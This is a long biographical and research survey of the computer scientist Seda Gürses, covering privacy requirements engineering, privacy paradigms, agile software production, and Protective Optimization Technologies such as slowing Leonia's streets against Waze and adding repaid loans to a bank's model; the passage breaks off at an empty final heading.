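# Seda Gürses: career and research, from privacy engineering in Leuven to computational infrastructures in Delft

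## Education, posts and collaborators

Seda Gürses is a computer scientist who studies privacy, software engineering and the power of the companies that run digital services. They are an associate professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands and an affiliate of COSIC, the computer security and cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium. The publications on their TU Delft staff profile, *Dr. F.S. (Seda) Gürses*, range from the engineering magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* to the media studies journal *Media, Culture & Society*, which partly explains why people read their work. Like many social scientists, Gürses criticises technology companies, but they also have a working knowledge of the tools that computer scientists build to protect personal data. They look for problems in how engineers decide what a system is for and how companies then produce it.

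### Requirements engineering and PETs

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that settles what a system should achieve in the world before anyone builds it. Gürses's doctoral thesis, *Multilateral Privacy Requirements Analysis in Online Social Networks* (2010), describes it as the phase in which engineers define how a "system-to-be" should behave in a given environment. For example, a hospital may require that only the staff who treat a patient learn the diagnosis. Passwords and encrypted disks are means of meeting that requirement, but because it concerns people in the hospital, they can all work perfectly and the requirement can still fail if a visitor reads the diagnosis off a screen at the front desk.

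Requirements also conflict, because the people around a system want different things from it. In a 2016 interview with DML Central, *Advocating for Online Privacy*, Gürses described meeting such a conflict early on, in an EU project to join up national online directories of women scientists. Polish directories gave a scientist's full CV and contact details. The German one hid anything that could identify her. Visitors searched by topic and then asked for the contact information of researchers in that field. Both approaches were meant to make women's work visible, but they reflected different views of how visibility might expose the women to profiling, harassment or damage to their reputation. Any merged directory would have to give up something that one side thought essential. Gürses asked who bears that loss and who decides, questions that no database technique can answer.

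Privacy-enhancing technologies, or PETs, are techniques that limit what others can collect or learn. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anonymous communication networks hide who is talking to whom, typically by passing each message through several relays so that no single relay can identify both the sender and the recipient. Other PETs let a person prove one fact, such as being over eighteen, without revealing a name or date of birth. PETs are supposed to reduce the need to trust a company to follow its privacy policy, because the company never receives the data or cannot read them. Much later, in Delft, Gürses studied how much of this protection survives when the same company also controls the phone and the servers.

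An engineer can choose an existing privacy-enhancing technology (PET) once it is clear what needs protecting, from whom and for whose sake. From their first thesis onwards, Gürses worked on the requirements engineering problem of establishing these things.

### From Redlands to Leuven

Gürses graduated from the University of Redlands in California in 1996 with a B.S. in mathematics and a B.A. in international relations and peace, according to the staff biography that KU Leuven still hosts. The biography next lists a *Diplom* in computing, roughly a master's degree, from Humboldt University in Berlin in April 2004. Gürses may have worked on free software for some of the years between. They told DML Central that they had begun by collaborating with free software developers and had presented the developers' plans for an online university at the Wizards of OS conference in Berlin, but the interview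 gives no date for this.

The Berlin thesis was titled *Multilateral Security Requirements Analysis*, and the publication list at KU Leuven names Wolfgang Coy and Thomas Santen as its advisors. "Multilateral" means that the analysis starts from the wishes of several parties with a stake in the system, which may clash, rather than only the owner's. Gürses used the word again over the next six years, in a 2006 paper with Santen and Bettina Berendt that applied the approach to privacy in environments full of small networked computers, and in the title of the doctorate.

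From May 2004 to January 2005, Gürses was a research assistant at the University of Bremen, in a group working on digital media in education. They then returned to Humboldt University, where they worked on the InterVal project in the Department of Information Systems until December 2007. Their publications from this period include a 2005 paper with Santen and other co-authors on how to elicit confidentiality requirements in practice, and two co-written 2007 chapters on sensor and ad hoc networks, one about security and the other about location services.

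Gürses moved to KU Leuven in February 2008 and completed a doctorate in the Department of Computer Science in May 2010. The doctorate was in the Hypermedia and Databases group (HMDB), where they had been a research assistant until February 2009. From March 2009 they worked at COSIC, which belongs to the Department of Electrical Engineering. They had a supervisor from each department: Berendt, the co-author from 2006, and Bart Preneel, the cryptographer who led COSIC. The jury included Santen, the legal scholar Serge Gutwirth, and Claudia Diaz, a specialist in privacy technologies at COSIC. The panel was unusually mixed for a computer science thesis, which suited Gürses's attempt to connect legal and social notions of privacy with the available technical solutions.

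### SPION and the burden on users

After the doctorate, Gürses stayed at COSIC as a postdoctoral researcher. They worked on privacy and security requirements in TAS³ and GINI, two EU projects about digital identity and data sharing. A third project, "Security and Privacy in Social Networks" (SPION), was about to start in 2010. The four-year project had funding from IWT, a Belgian innovation agency, and Gürses became its coordinator.

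According to *Seda Gürses*, a speaker page from the Berlin internet conference re:publica, SPION's main objective was to improve the infrastructure of online social networks so as to reduce the "over-responsibilization of end-users". The term describes a common pattern in which a company designs a service that exposes people, adds a page of settings, and then treats exposure as the user's own carelessness. Gürses later explained her objection in DML Central by comparing privacy training to dietary advice. Telling people to eat well is absurd if they have little money and their local supermarket stocks only cheap, unhealthy food, and it draws attention away from whoever decides what the store sells. By the same reasoning, privacy training can teach people a few useful tricks without solving the larger problem.

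SPION's aim required researchers from other fields as well as cryptographers. One SPION report, by Van Alsenoy, De Groef and colleagues, had contributors from a law centre and several computer science groups in Leuven, a media research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. They included Berendt and Ero Balsa. Balsa, then at COSIC, later worked with Gürses again on optimization systems.

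### New York, Princeton and Delft

After posts in computing and engineering departments, Gürses was due to move to New York University (NYU) in September 2013. *Seda Gurses*, a profile from ISTC Social Computing, an Intel research centre that Gürses also joined, places them in Media, Culture and Communication with Helen Nissenbaum and Erica Robles-Anderson from that month. In their own biography for Speakerinnen, a directory of women speakers, Gürses also listed an affiliation with the Information Law Institute at NYU's law school.

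TU Delft lists three later positions without years: a research post at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, a post-doctoral fellowship of the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO) at COSIC, and the post in Delft. DML Central described Gürses as "now based at Princeton" in June 2016, so Gürses had moved there by then. Monoskop's *Seda Gürses*, a wiki biography marked 2019, lists them as an FWO fellow at COSIC and an associate fellow at Princeton, which suggests that the two affiliations overlapped for a time.

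Data School's *Introduction*, a text for a course module, cites a 2020 seminar on programmable infrastructures that Gürses ran at Delft with Martha Poon and Roel Dobbe. Gürses therefore moved there no later than 2020 and, if the wiki biography was up to date, not long before. The exact starting month is unclear.

As of 2026, Gürses is an associate professor in the Department of Multi-Actor Systems at TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, according to a university profile that lists ancillary activities up to September 2026. Gürses's author page at Internet Policy Review, a journal on internet regulation, lists the same title. According to that page, Gürses's current research examines how changes in the business of computing and in software production left computational infrastructures under the control of big technology companies. The faculty suits this research because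 it includes both engineers and policy researchers.

### Collaborators

Gürses has written most of her best-known work with co-authors, who often influenced its direction. Diaz led the privacy group inside COSIC and knew what PETs can and cannot hide. She also shared Gürses's impatience with narrow definitions. In *Two tales of privacy in online social networks*, she and Gürses argued that computer scientists had split privacy in social networks into surveillance, institutional and social problems and treated them as if they were independent. In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), Gürses, Diaz and Carmela Troncoso, who works on privacy and cryptography, tried to describe what engineers actually do when they build privacy into a system. The three returned to the subject in 2015.

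Nissenbaum is a philosopher best known for contextual integrity, the idea that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting it comes from. For example, a doctor may share what a patient says with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The Information Law Institute's *People* page lists her as the institute's former director, the founder of its Privacy Research Group, and a contributor to the software tools TrackMeNot and AdNauseam. TrackMeNot sends decoy queries to search engines, and AdNauseam clicks on advertisements indiscriminately. Both add noise to the profiles that companies build. This work made her a natural colleague for Gürses, whose later proposals also have people push back at a service from the outside. In 2017 Nissenbaum, Gürses and Sebastian Benthall published a survey of how computer scientists had used contextual integrity.

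Gürses worked with Joris van Hoboken, a scholar of information law, to understand how the software industry moved from boxed programs to online services. She described this work in Phenomenal World's *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019), a joint interview with the computer scientist Rebekah Overdorf. In the 1990s a company sold a program and could not see how it was used afterwards, whereas an online service sends its maker data on every click. Poon, who had studied the 2008 financial crisis, joined them in looking at the political economy of these systems. Gürses learned from her that lenders charge risky borrowers higher interest rather than simply turning them away. Making credit scoring fairer by letting more people in may therefore not help those people if the loans they get have bad terms.

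These conversations led to Protective Optimization Technologies (POTs), tools with which people can counter the harms of a digital service without its provider's help. The group that developed them drew heavily on computer security. Overdorf had used machine learning to attack and defend private systems, and Bogdan Kulynych studied how to fool machine learning models. Balsa worked on obfuscation (deliberately producing misleading data), and Troncoso again supplied the cryptography. In Delft, Gürses gained a new co-author, Agathe Balayn, with whom she wrote about the limits of "debiasing" as a policy for AI.

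### Committees, artists and activists

Gürses has also served on MSI-AUT, a Council of Europe expert group on artificial intelligence and human rights. They were on the steering committee of the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, then known as FAT*. They also co-chaired its CRAFT programme, which was for "critiquing and rethinking" the conference's own subject. Gürses has doubts about much of the fairness research that the conference publishes, and CRAFT gave people a place to raise such doubts there.

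During the Covid-19 pandemic, Gürses was a member of the team behind DP-3T, a protocol for warning people who had been near an infected person. Phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth and check for matches themselves, so no authority needs a central record of who met whom. Google and Apple later adopted the protocol, according to TU Delft.

Gürses's ties to art and activism predate most of their academic posts. They worked for years with Constant, an arts collective in Brussels, before becoming a member. From 2012 they taught a course with the collective, "networked social", at the École de Recherche Graphique, a Brussels art school. Gürses has also supported Alternatif Bilişim, a digital rights association in Turkey. In New York, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, they helped to start a "Women and Surveillance" group, which ran sessions on digital self-defence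 and asked what women and trans people, rather than an imagined average user, had reason to fear.

Gürses founded the Institute for Technology in the Public Interest with Miriyam Aouragh, Helen Pritchard and Femke Snelting. Data School describes the institute as a gathering of activists, artists, engineers and theorists.

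## Privacy engineering: the Leuven thesis and the New York papers

Privacy engineering covers methods for building privacy protection into systems as people design and run them. By 2010 computer scientists had produced many privacy tools, and lawyers and sociologists had many ideas about what privacy is, but an engineer working on a particular system had no good way to use those ideas to choose tools. Gürses's thesis offers a method for doing so. Their papers from New York and Princeton then raise the question of whether such a method still works when companies never finish the systems they build.

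### Three ideas of privacy

In *Multilateral Privacy Requirements Analysis in Online Social Networks*, Gürses takes from law the view that privacy is contextual, relational and non-absolute, meaning that it depends on the setting, concerns dealings between people, and sometimes has to give way to other interests. Two users may disagree about whether the same photo harms them, one user may expose another by posting it, and a picture that seems harmless at twenty may look different at forty. Many ordinary requirements are simpler. For example, everyone can agree on what it means for a page to load within a second, and it will mean the same next year. Gürses concluded that the existing concepts of requirements engineering did not handle these features of privacy well.

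This is why the analysis has to be multilateral. Preibusch, Hoser, Gürses and Berendt had already argued in *Ubiquitous Social Networks* (2007) that privacy needs belong to people's social networks as well as to individuals. Gürses, Rizk and Günther give a good example in *Privacy Design in Online Social Networks* (2008). StudiVZ, a German social network, let users see who had visited their profiles, but visitors could switch the feature off. When a profile's owner wants to know who has been looking and the visitor wants to look unseen, no setting satisfies both.

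Gürses sorted technical research on privacy into three paradigms by the notion of privacy behind it. A summer school talk by Gürses (2016), *Privacy Research Paradigms, Privacy Engineering and the Agile Turn*, matches each with typical technologies. One paradigm, privacy as confidentiality, means keeping information from others. Its slogan is "the right to be let alone", from the American lawyers Warren and Brandeis. Its tools, such as encrypted messaging, aim for mathematical guarantees.

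Under privacy as control, organisations still hold personal data, but people have a say in what they hand over and on what terms. One technology for this is purpose-based access control. A shop's database might record that the shop collected an address for delivery, and so let warehouse staff read it but not the marketing department. This works only if the shop runs the database honestly.

Privacy as practice draws on the information scholar Philip Agre, who defined privacy as "the freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction of one's identity". On this view, people work out boundaries as they deal with each other, sometimes by revealing something, as when someone hangs a "do not disturb" sign on a door. A privacy nudge, such as a warning before a user posts something in anger, is meant to help people judge where to set those boundaries.

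Suppose a nurse posts a party photo for her friends, and her manager sees it. Encryption could have kept the photo from the site's operator, but it would not have stopped a friend from showing it to the manager. Control rights would let the nurse ask the operator what it did with the photo. A better interface might have shown her, before she posted the photo, that her manager could see it. Each paradigm deals with a different part of the problem, and Gürses argued that engineers should consider all three.

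### From a concern to a constraint

Engineers usually ask clients what they want, but a social network has millions of users, many of whom have never thought about what could go wrong, so Gürses needed other ways to find their concerns. For the 2008 paper, Gürses and colleagues searched Google News and the link-sharing site Digg for articles about privacy breaches in social networks, published between October 2007 and March 2008. Of the articles returned, 69 of 380 from Google and 55 of 154 from Digg discussed such breaches. The three researchers tagged these articles, studied well-known breaches on Facebook and MySpace, and settled on four categories. The method finds breaches that journalists and vocal users noticed, but would miss any harm that nobody traced back to the site. For the thesis, Gürses also assessed the existing techniques for eliciting concerns, proposed a new one, and adapted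 a method for comparing stakeholders' viewpoints.

The 2008 paper's category of "indeterminate visibility" is close to the thesis's main concern, "unforeseeable visibility", in which a post reaches people its author did not expect. Sometimes users misread the settings. Providers also have an interest in making profiles more public, and friends control some of the same information. With a "friends of friends" setting, other people partly decide who sees a post. Someone with 150 friends, each of whom has 150 others, may be showing a post to as many as 22,650 people.

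The thesis links three concepts so that an engineer can turn a complaint into something a system can satisfy. A privacy concern is a stakeholder's worry about the system, a privacy goal is what the system should achieve in response, and a privacy constraint is a precise, measurable property that the engineer can build and test.

The nurse's concern is that a post meant for friends reached her manager. A suitable goal would be for her to know who will see a post before she publishes it. The 2008 paper suggests measures that would help, such as a label on each item showing who can see it and a picture of everyone a friends-of-friends setting reaches. An engineer could turn these into a constraint that a tester can check: the site must show the nurse her audience before publication and must not enlarge it later without her consent.

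The other parties' wishes matter again at this stage. The provider may want the photo to have a larger audience than the nurse does, and a friend who appears in it may want a smaller one. The constraint also doesn't fully address the concern, since a friend can still copy the photo and send it to the manager. An engineer who kept the whole chain could see this gap, which might be missed if only the constraint were written down.

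Visibility on social networks also involves more than confidentiality. Once a secret is out, nobody can make it secret again, but users can hide a profile that used to be public or open one that they used to hide. The 2008 paper counts both as legitimate privacy goals.

In the thesis, Gürses carried out a multilateral analysis of the design elements that make visibility hard to foresee, then evaluated the concepts themselves and reported that the approach makes it easier to elicit concerns from a very wide audience. This is fairly limited support for the method, because its own author applied it, and only to one concern in one kind of system. Such a test can show that the steps from concern to constraint are coherent, but not that other engineers would find the method usable or arrive at similar constraints.

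### The activist and the consumer

The thesis presented the paradigms side by side. In "Two tales", Gürses and Diaz went further and argued that the problems the paradigms address affect one another. COSIC's list of Gürses's publications includes a 2012 submission to the same magazine, apparently an earlier version, titled "An Activist and a Consumer meet at a social network". The activist, the typical user in research on PETs, needs protection from a state and the companies that cooperate with it. The consumer, the typical user in research on social privacy, wants to avoid embarrassment in front of family, friends and employers.

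They argue that a provider's decisions can cause problems in users' social lives. Facebook changed its privacy settings several times and added features, such as the News Feed, that made information more available regardless of what users had chosen. When a user then has trouble with a friend, the cause may be a design decision by the company, even if the user seems to have been careless. Researchers who study only users' mistakes will miss this cause.

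In another example, which runs the opposite way, friends tag each other in photos for ordinary social reasons. Combined with face recognition, the tags help a provider recognise people in other pictures, and the police could use this to identify protesters. Removing one's own tag, a common way of keeping a low profile, then protects an activist much less than it seems to.

These arguments are persuasive because anyone can check the mechanism each one describes. The wider comparison of the two research communities is looser, and Gürses and Diaz admit that they pass over many subtleties and leave out institutional privacy. But it shows a conflict that better cooperation might not resolve. PETs help people speak without interference, whatever they say, while a nudge that warns users about a sensitive post encourages them to say less, and somebody has to decide which subjects are sensitive.

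Companies also had more reason to adopt one kind of research than the other. Several prototypes encrypted users' posts so that the provider could not read them. One browser plug-in, Scramble!, let a user choose which friends could decrypt a status update. None of these tools gained a significant user base, partly because they were hard to use, and they threatened the providers' advertising business. Some findings from social privacy research did reach commercial networks, because companies want their customers to feel comfortable.

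"Engineering Privacy by Design" (2011) deals more directly with engineering practice. Regulators were asking companies for "privacy by design", but its principles were too vague to build from. Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz proposed that engineers start with data minimisation and showed what this meant in two systems. The organiser of an electronic petition needs to count valid signatures but not to know who signed. The operator of a road toll scheme needs to know whom to bill but not where they drove. The engineer therefore hides identity in the petition and location in the toll scheme, a choice determined only by each system's purpose. Starting with data minimisation gives confidentiality a priority that it did not have in the thesis.

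The three paradigms were only partly adopted in the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a British reference work that sets out what specialists in the field should know. Its privacy chapter, by Troncoso (2019), *Privacy & Online Rights Knowledge Area*, divides privacy technologies into confidentiality, informational control and transparency, which means showing users what data they have exposed and who has accessed them. Transparency takes the place of practice, although Troncoso quotes Agre's definition in her introduction. She sets such definitions aside as too abstract for designers and describes privacy problems as security engineers do, in terms of an adversary and the information to protect from it. That framework does not easily account for people who are still negotiating what they want to reveal.

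Troncoso cites no source where she introduces the three paradigms. She had been writing with Gürses since at least 2011, so the chapter is better evidence that collaborators shared a vocabulary than that others adopted it independently. Degeling's *Personalized Concepts of Privacy* offers some evidence of independent adoption. It applies the term "privacy as confidentiality" to most computer science research on privacy and credits a 2009 paper by Gürses, Preneel and Berendt.

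### Norms and politics

Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum (2017), in *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science*, surveyed computer science research that used contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's philosophical theory of privacy. They found that a system's architecture influenced how its designers used the theory, and that "context" meant different things in different papers, not always what Nissenbaum meant. Computer scientists also did not engage with the theory's normative side and took their motivation from their own disciplines. This omission is serious because software can enforce a rule about medical records perfectly without anyone having asked whether the rule is a good one. The survey also faulted the theory, which, as Benthall (2018) explains in *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*, assumes separate social settings with their own norms, while engineers build platforms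 on which information crosses from one setting to another. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #6* describes a project in which Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Michael Tschantz took up part of this problem by trying to define "context" formally.

In *Crypto and empire* (2016), Gürses, Kundnani and Van Hoboken examined the campaign against surveillance that followed the Snowden disclosures. They supported the campaign but objected to how its advocates presented the problem. Advocates warned that mass surveillance was replacing targeted surveillance, offered encryption as the main defence, and often made the case in economic terms. This suggested that targeted surveillance was acceptable, and it left out the people states already targeted. Gürses and her colleagues wanted a debate that drew on those people's experience and took account of race, gender, class and colonial history.

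George Danezis, a privacy engineer who had written with Gürses, published a critical reply within 48 hours. Gürses and colleagues drafted notes for an answer on a shared notepad hosted by Constant, quoting parts of his reply. Danezis thought that states might choose targets purely on national and economic interests. He argued from a surveillance case in Greece that only technical protection and technological sovereignty could have made a difference, and he complained that the article dismissed every other kind of political argument as apolitical. Gürses and colleagues accept that encryption is a good response, but they point out that the Greek case concerned an elite and ask what encryption would do for migrants whose movements the authorities police. They also suspect that the experts' consensus depends on who is absent from the discussion.

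According to the notes, the meaning of "end-to-end" encryption depends on who counts as an end. Governments rarely go to court over encryption between a user and a company's website, since the company can still read the data. They do fight encryption between two individuals, and tend to cite terrorism as the reason. This seems right, but it also shows why Danezis cared so much about the technical side. In *Cryptography and Collective Power*, Rosenbloom found that cryptography has helped grassroots organisers in some ways and hindered them in others, which gives some support to both camps.

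### The agile turn

Gürses's work with van Hoboken on software production poses a bigger problem for the thesis than any of these debates. They studied what this report calls agile production, in which companies make software as constantly updated online services and decide what to change by monitoring users and testing changes on them. In *Privacy after the Agile Turn* (2018), they trace it to three shifts in the industry.

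Software companies used to sell boxed programs and now mostly provide services. A copy of Microsoft Word ran on the buyer's computer, and the buyer could keep an old version for years. With Office 365, the provider updates the software on its own servers and deals with the customer for as long as the customer uses it. Services also rely on other services. In the 2016 talk, Gürses gave the example of a photo album website, which may use separate suppliers for logins, payments, maps, analytics and advertising. A rule that assigns duties to a product's single maker is hard to apply here, because the album company may not know what its suppliers record, and a supplier may know little about the album company's users.

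Development methods have changed too. Under the waterfall model, engineers settle the requirements, design the architecture, write the program, verify it and then maintain it. Agile teams work in short cycles and prefer responding to change over following a plan. A regulator or privacy officer can assess a waterfall project before its release and expect the findings to stay roughly true. An assessment of an agile service may be out of date within two weeks, and users who consented at the start end up using features that did not exist then.

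This affects Gürses's own method, because the thesis places requirements engineering before the system exists. The nurse's site might satisfy its constraint on Monday, but on Thursday its developers might test a new audience menu on half the users, including the nurse. Somebody would have to go through the chain again for each such change.

The move from personal computers to the cloud, where companies rent computing power and storage on remote machines, takes data and programs off the user's device and makes them easier to connect. Gürses quoted an order from Amazon, dated to about 2001 or 2002, that required every team to offer its data and functions to other teams through network interfaces designed so that outside developers could use them too. Rules that treat a database as one organisation's closed system are poorly suited to such connected services. Gürses remarked in the talk that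 data protection dates from the time of mainframes.

Gürses and van Hoboken observe that developers in this setting need behavioural data to find faults, compare designs and decide which features to keep. This purpose is separate from selling the data or targeting advertisements, which critics of data collection usually assume to be the company's aim. A ban on selling data would leave this collection in place, and data minimisation would interfere with the developers' work.

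The talk drew on a literature review, 42 interviews, industry white papers, and legal and policy texts. Interviewees included developers, product managers, data engineers, privacy officers and people who run tests on users. Gürses called the study exploratory and a work in progress, and the slides don't show how interviewees were selected or how many held each view. The interviews are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about how agile production creates privacy problems, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common those problems are. According to the talk, rapid change can also help security because attackers have less time to learn how a system works. However, teams release immature code and may skip threat analysis.

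Later work supports part of the argument, though the evidence concerns researchers rather than companies. Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020), in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, systematically studied the academic literature and found that it typically ignores services and agile methods in order to reach general results, even though no single designer controls the systems that these practices produce. The legal side of the argument needs some qualification. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply a month after the chapter appeared online, requires data protection by design both when an organisation chooses how to process data and while it processes them, so the law does not assume a finished product throughout. Rommetveit and van Dijk (2022), in *Privacy engineering and the techno-regulatory imaginary*, describe how a profession of privacy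 engineers emerged to put this approach into effect. These engineers still have to deal with the long chains of suppliers and the constant changes that Gürses and van Hoboken described. Gürses was still working on the subject in Bertulfo and Gürses (2026), *Engineering infrastructural power over software production*.

In her talk, Gürses also returned to Agre, whose 1994 account of "capture" explains why this matters to people outside the industry. To record an activity, designers break it into standard steps, then get people to follow those steps so that a computer can track the activity. A courier who once simply delivered parcels now taps a screen at pickup, at the door and after the signature, and a manager can time each stage. Gürses pointed out that Agre was writing when software came in boxes, and designers who wanted to change the steps had to wait for the next version. The provider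 of an online service can change them overnight and measure how the courier responds.

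## Protective Optimization Technologies and the critique of algorithmic fairness

Companies that test changes on their users can also have software search for the most profitable changes. Gürses and their co-authors call the result an optimization system, a digital service that continually adjusts itself and its surroundings to maximize a goal its provider sets. Ride-hailing apps set prices this way, and advertising networks choose which advertisements to show. *Stirring the POTs* (Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa, 2018) contrasts these services with older information systems, which stored and organized knowledge and whose main risk was surveillance. An optimization system uses its knowledge to change what people do, so it can harm people even if it holds no data about them.

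Gürses and her co-authors use Waze, Google's navigation app, as their standard example. When a highway jams, Waze sends drivers through nearby residential streets. The drivers save time, but residents get noise and danger, and the town has to repair and police its roads more often. These are externalities, burdens that a system imposes on users, non-users or surroundings and that its provider does not bear. Companies create others when they try out untested features on their users, or when they sell speech recognition that fails for women because it was trained on men's voices.

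### What fairness methods leave out

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness mostly look for harm in an algorithm's inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank's model rejects creditworthy young people more often than creditworthy older people. A fairness method can rebalance the training data or adjust the model's decisions until the two error rates match. The bank usually has to apply the method, since it controls the model.

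In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018), Overdorf, Kulynych, Gürses and colleagues doubted that providers would always be willing or able to correct the harms their systems cause. Waze gains little by keeping traffic away from residents who don't use it. Uber could give drivers of every background the same access to well-paid fares and still hold down pay for all drivers. Other providers are willing to act but lack the means. Pokémon Go, a game that people play on a map of the real world, offered less to players in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of imbalances in its map data, and its maker had difficulty correcting this.

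Most of these examples come from press reports about a few companies. They show that trust in providers can be misplaced, but not how often it is. The group also accepted that better design by providers was "absolutely necessary", so it objected to relying on such design alone.

In *POTs* (2018), Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues developed the argument further. The final version, from January 2020, draws on requirements engineering, Gürses's original field. The software engineer Michael Jackson distinguished between the machine and the world. A requirement describes what should be true in the world, while a specification describes how the machine should behave where it meets the world. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if the rest of the world behaves as the engineers assumed.

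The paper's example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and police patrol accordingly. A fairness specification might be that the forecasts are equally accurate for different groups. The requirement is presumably that residents are safer and that the police don't burden some neighbourhoods unjustly. However, officers record more offences where they patrol more, and the software uses these records in its next forecast, which may send officers back to the same streets. Its inputs and outputs don't include how officers treat people there. The software can therefore meet its specification without meeting the requirement.

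### The model

The final version of the paper states this argument mathematically. Let θ be the design of a system, meaning all the settings its provider can choose. U(θ) is the provider's utility, such as its profit. B(θ) is the true benefit to society, including non-users and surroundings. Overdorf and her co-authors call B(θ) the "god's view" because nobody can observe it directly, so the provider has to work with its own version, B̂(θ).

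The model assumes an unusually well-meaning provider. It considers only designs that are Pareto-optimal, which means that it could not improve U without lowering B̂ or the other way round, and among these it picks the design with the highest B̂. Call this design θ*. If the provider had known B and followed the same procedure, it would have picked another design, θ°. The externality is the difference in true benefit between them:

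ΔB = B(θ°) − B(θ*)

For example, suppose one routing policy saves drivers 100 hours a day but harms residents by the equivalent of 60, while another saves drivers 80 hours and harms residents by the equivalent of 10. A provider whose B̂ counts only drivers picks the first policy. The true benefits, which include the effects on residents, are 40 and 70 hours, so the externality is 30 hours a day. The provider caused it without ill will, by leaving residents out of its calculation.

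An appendix estimates how much it would help if the provider shifted a little weight from B̂ to B. It assumes that the functions are smooth and strictly concave and that the provider is close to its own idea of the social optimum. Under these assumptions, the true benefit initially rises at a rate at least proportional to ‖∇B(θ*)‖², the square of the slope of B at the chosen design. A provider therefore does the most damage when it overlooks something that matters a great deal to people, and even a slight correction then helps considerably. Someone still has to define B, which includes deciding whose losses count.

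Protective Optimization Technologies (POTs) let the people affected make such corrections themselves. The idea came from improvised tactics. Residents reported false road closures to Waze, and Uber drivers switched off their apps together until the apparent shortage pushed up fares. Some Pokémon Go players added imaginary parks to OpenStreetMap, the public map the game relied on, to make more creatures appear nearby.

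The people who deploy a POT, whom the paper calls protectors, can't set θ. They can only make some change a to the system's inputs or surroundings, at a cost C(a). The provider's software then optimizes again and arrives at a new design, θ*(a). If the protectors want a benefit of at least b, their problem is to

minimize C(a), subject to B(θ*(a)) ≥ b.

This is a two-level problem because the protectors' optimization contains the provider's. The protectors have to predict how the system will respond before they can tell which change takes the fewest resources. Residents who report a false accident without predicting Waze's response may find that it sends cars down the next street, and that the cars still reach the residents' street from there.

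### Slowing the streets of Leonia

Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, tried to reduce through traffic by closing roads, but a court ruled its ordinance invalid in 2018. The researchers asked whether the town could instead make its streets slow enough that Waze would leave drivers on the highway.

They represented Leonia as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments. Each segment has a normal travel time, a delay the town could add, for instance by lowering the speed limit, and a cost for adding it. The algorithm looks for the cheapest set of segments to slow so that every route through town takes at least a chosen time. If the town slowed only the fastest route, Waze would switch to the second fastest.

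Without any changes, Waze diverts traffic once the highway slows to about 31 mph. If Leonia can add up to 25% to the travel time on a segment, highway traffic has to slow to 26 mph before Waze diverts it. With up to 75%, the threshold falls to 19 mph. Lower thresholds are better for the town because its streets stay quiet in all but the worst jams.

A town cannot slow outsiders on a street without slowing its own residents too. The milder plan would lower a 25 mph speed limit to 20 mph, so a four-minute drive entirely on slowed streets would take up to five minutes. The stronger plan would lower the limit to about 14 mph, and the same drive would take up to seven minutes. Keeping costs down limits the number of segments affected, and a town could assign a high cost to streets that ambulances use.

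The method also worked on Fremont, California, which has 9,215 junctions and 19,313 road segments. It identified roads where lower speeds would lengthen a trip across town from 8.5 to 15.25 minutes. These results are calculations on maps, and they assume that Waze recommends the fastest route and that traffic moves at the new speeds. Nobody tested whether drivers would obey a 14 mph limit, or where they would go instead.

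### Repaying loans for other people

The credit-scoring case uses a public dataset of 1,000 German loans, 70% of which were repaid. The researchers simulated a bank that learns from such data which applicants to accept. They wanted to reduce false negatives, which here are applicants the bank rejects who would have repaid.

The protectors in this case take out loans and repay them, which adds favourable examples to the bank's data. To choose the loans, the algorithm tests applications that the bank would accept. It adds each one to the data in turn, retrains the bank's model, and measures the errors on the group that the protectors want to help. It then selects the loans that helped most. Ten added loans cut false negatives by nine, or by seven when the researchers added noise to the simulation.

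An earlier version of the paper tested a different model on 22 applicants with little money in their accounts, all of whom the bank had wrongly refused. Five protectors raised this group's acceptance rate from zero to about 30%. The acceptance rate for everyone else also rose slightly.

The results show that a few well-chosen records can shift a small model, but real protectors would be in a weaker position. They would have to know or approximate the bank's model and data, and they would need enough money and good enough credit to borrow on others' behalf. Ten loans are 1% of a set of 1,000, but the same share of a million records would be 10,000 loans. Any system that draws on a very large number of inputs is hard for a small group to influence this way. An accepted application may also leave someone with a debt they can't repay, a risk that Overdorf and her co-authors acknowledge.

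### Objections and replies

Providers can retaliate, as Waze has done by banning accounts for reporting false incidents. Such bans do the most harm to people who depend on the service. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes how this kind of conflict might escalate. Protesters cover their faces to defeat facial recognition, and the state adopts software that can recognize covered faces. After a few more rounds, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which leaves the protesters under harsher surveillance than before.

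Overdorf and colleagues reply that their framework accounts for retaliation, since protectors and providers can each factor in the other's likely moves. This helps with planning, but the provider still has more data and engineers and can change the system at any time. The researchers concede that in a contest between several POTs, the people with the most knowledge and resources would probably win.

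Gürses and colleagues point out that some people already manipulate algorithmic systems. Companies pay specialists to raise their position in search results, and spammers study the filters meant to stop them. Protective optimization technologies (POTs) would make similar methods available to others. This is a good argument for building tools for ordinary people, but it doesn't show that they would use them as effectively as a company with a budget for such work.

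POTs can also move harm elsewhere. If Leonia keeps cars out, some may go through the next town. Gürses and colleagues admit that any choice of benefit function will leave some people worse off, and that a POT can reproduce all the faults of the system it opposes. They answer the charge of free riding by saying that optimization systems already allow it, as when Waze's drivers take advantage of other people's streets. That reply works for the drivers but not for residents of the next town, who may never have used Waze and had no say in Leonia's plan.

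The authors reply to the charge of dishonesty that these systems are built to steer behaviour, not to record the truth, so a false report works as feedback about a harm the provider ignored. But other people may rely on the same data. An imaginary footpath added to OpenStreetMap to influence Pokémon Go could mislead a walker. Leonia's plan avoids this problem because the town would actually slow traffic on its streets and could announce the change.

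### Data leverage and collective action

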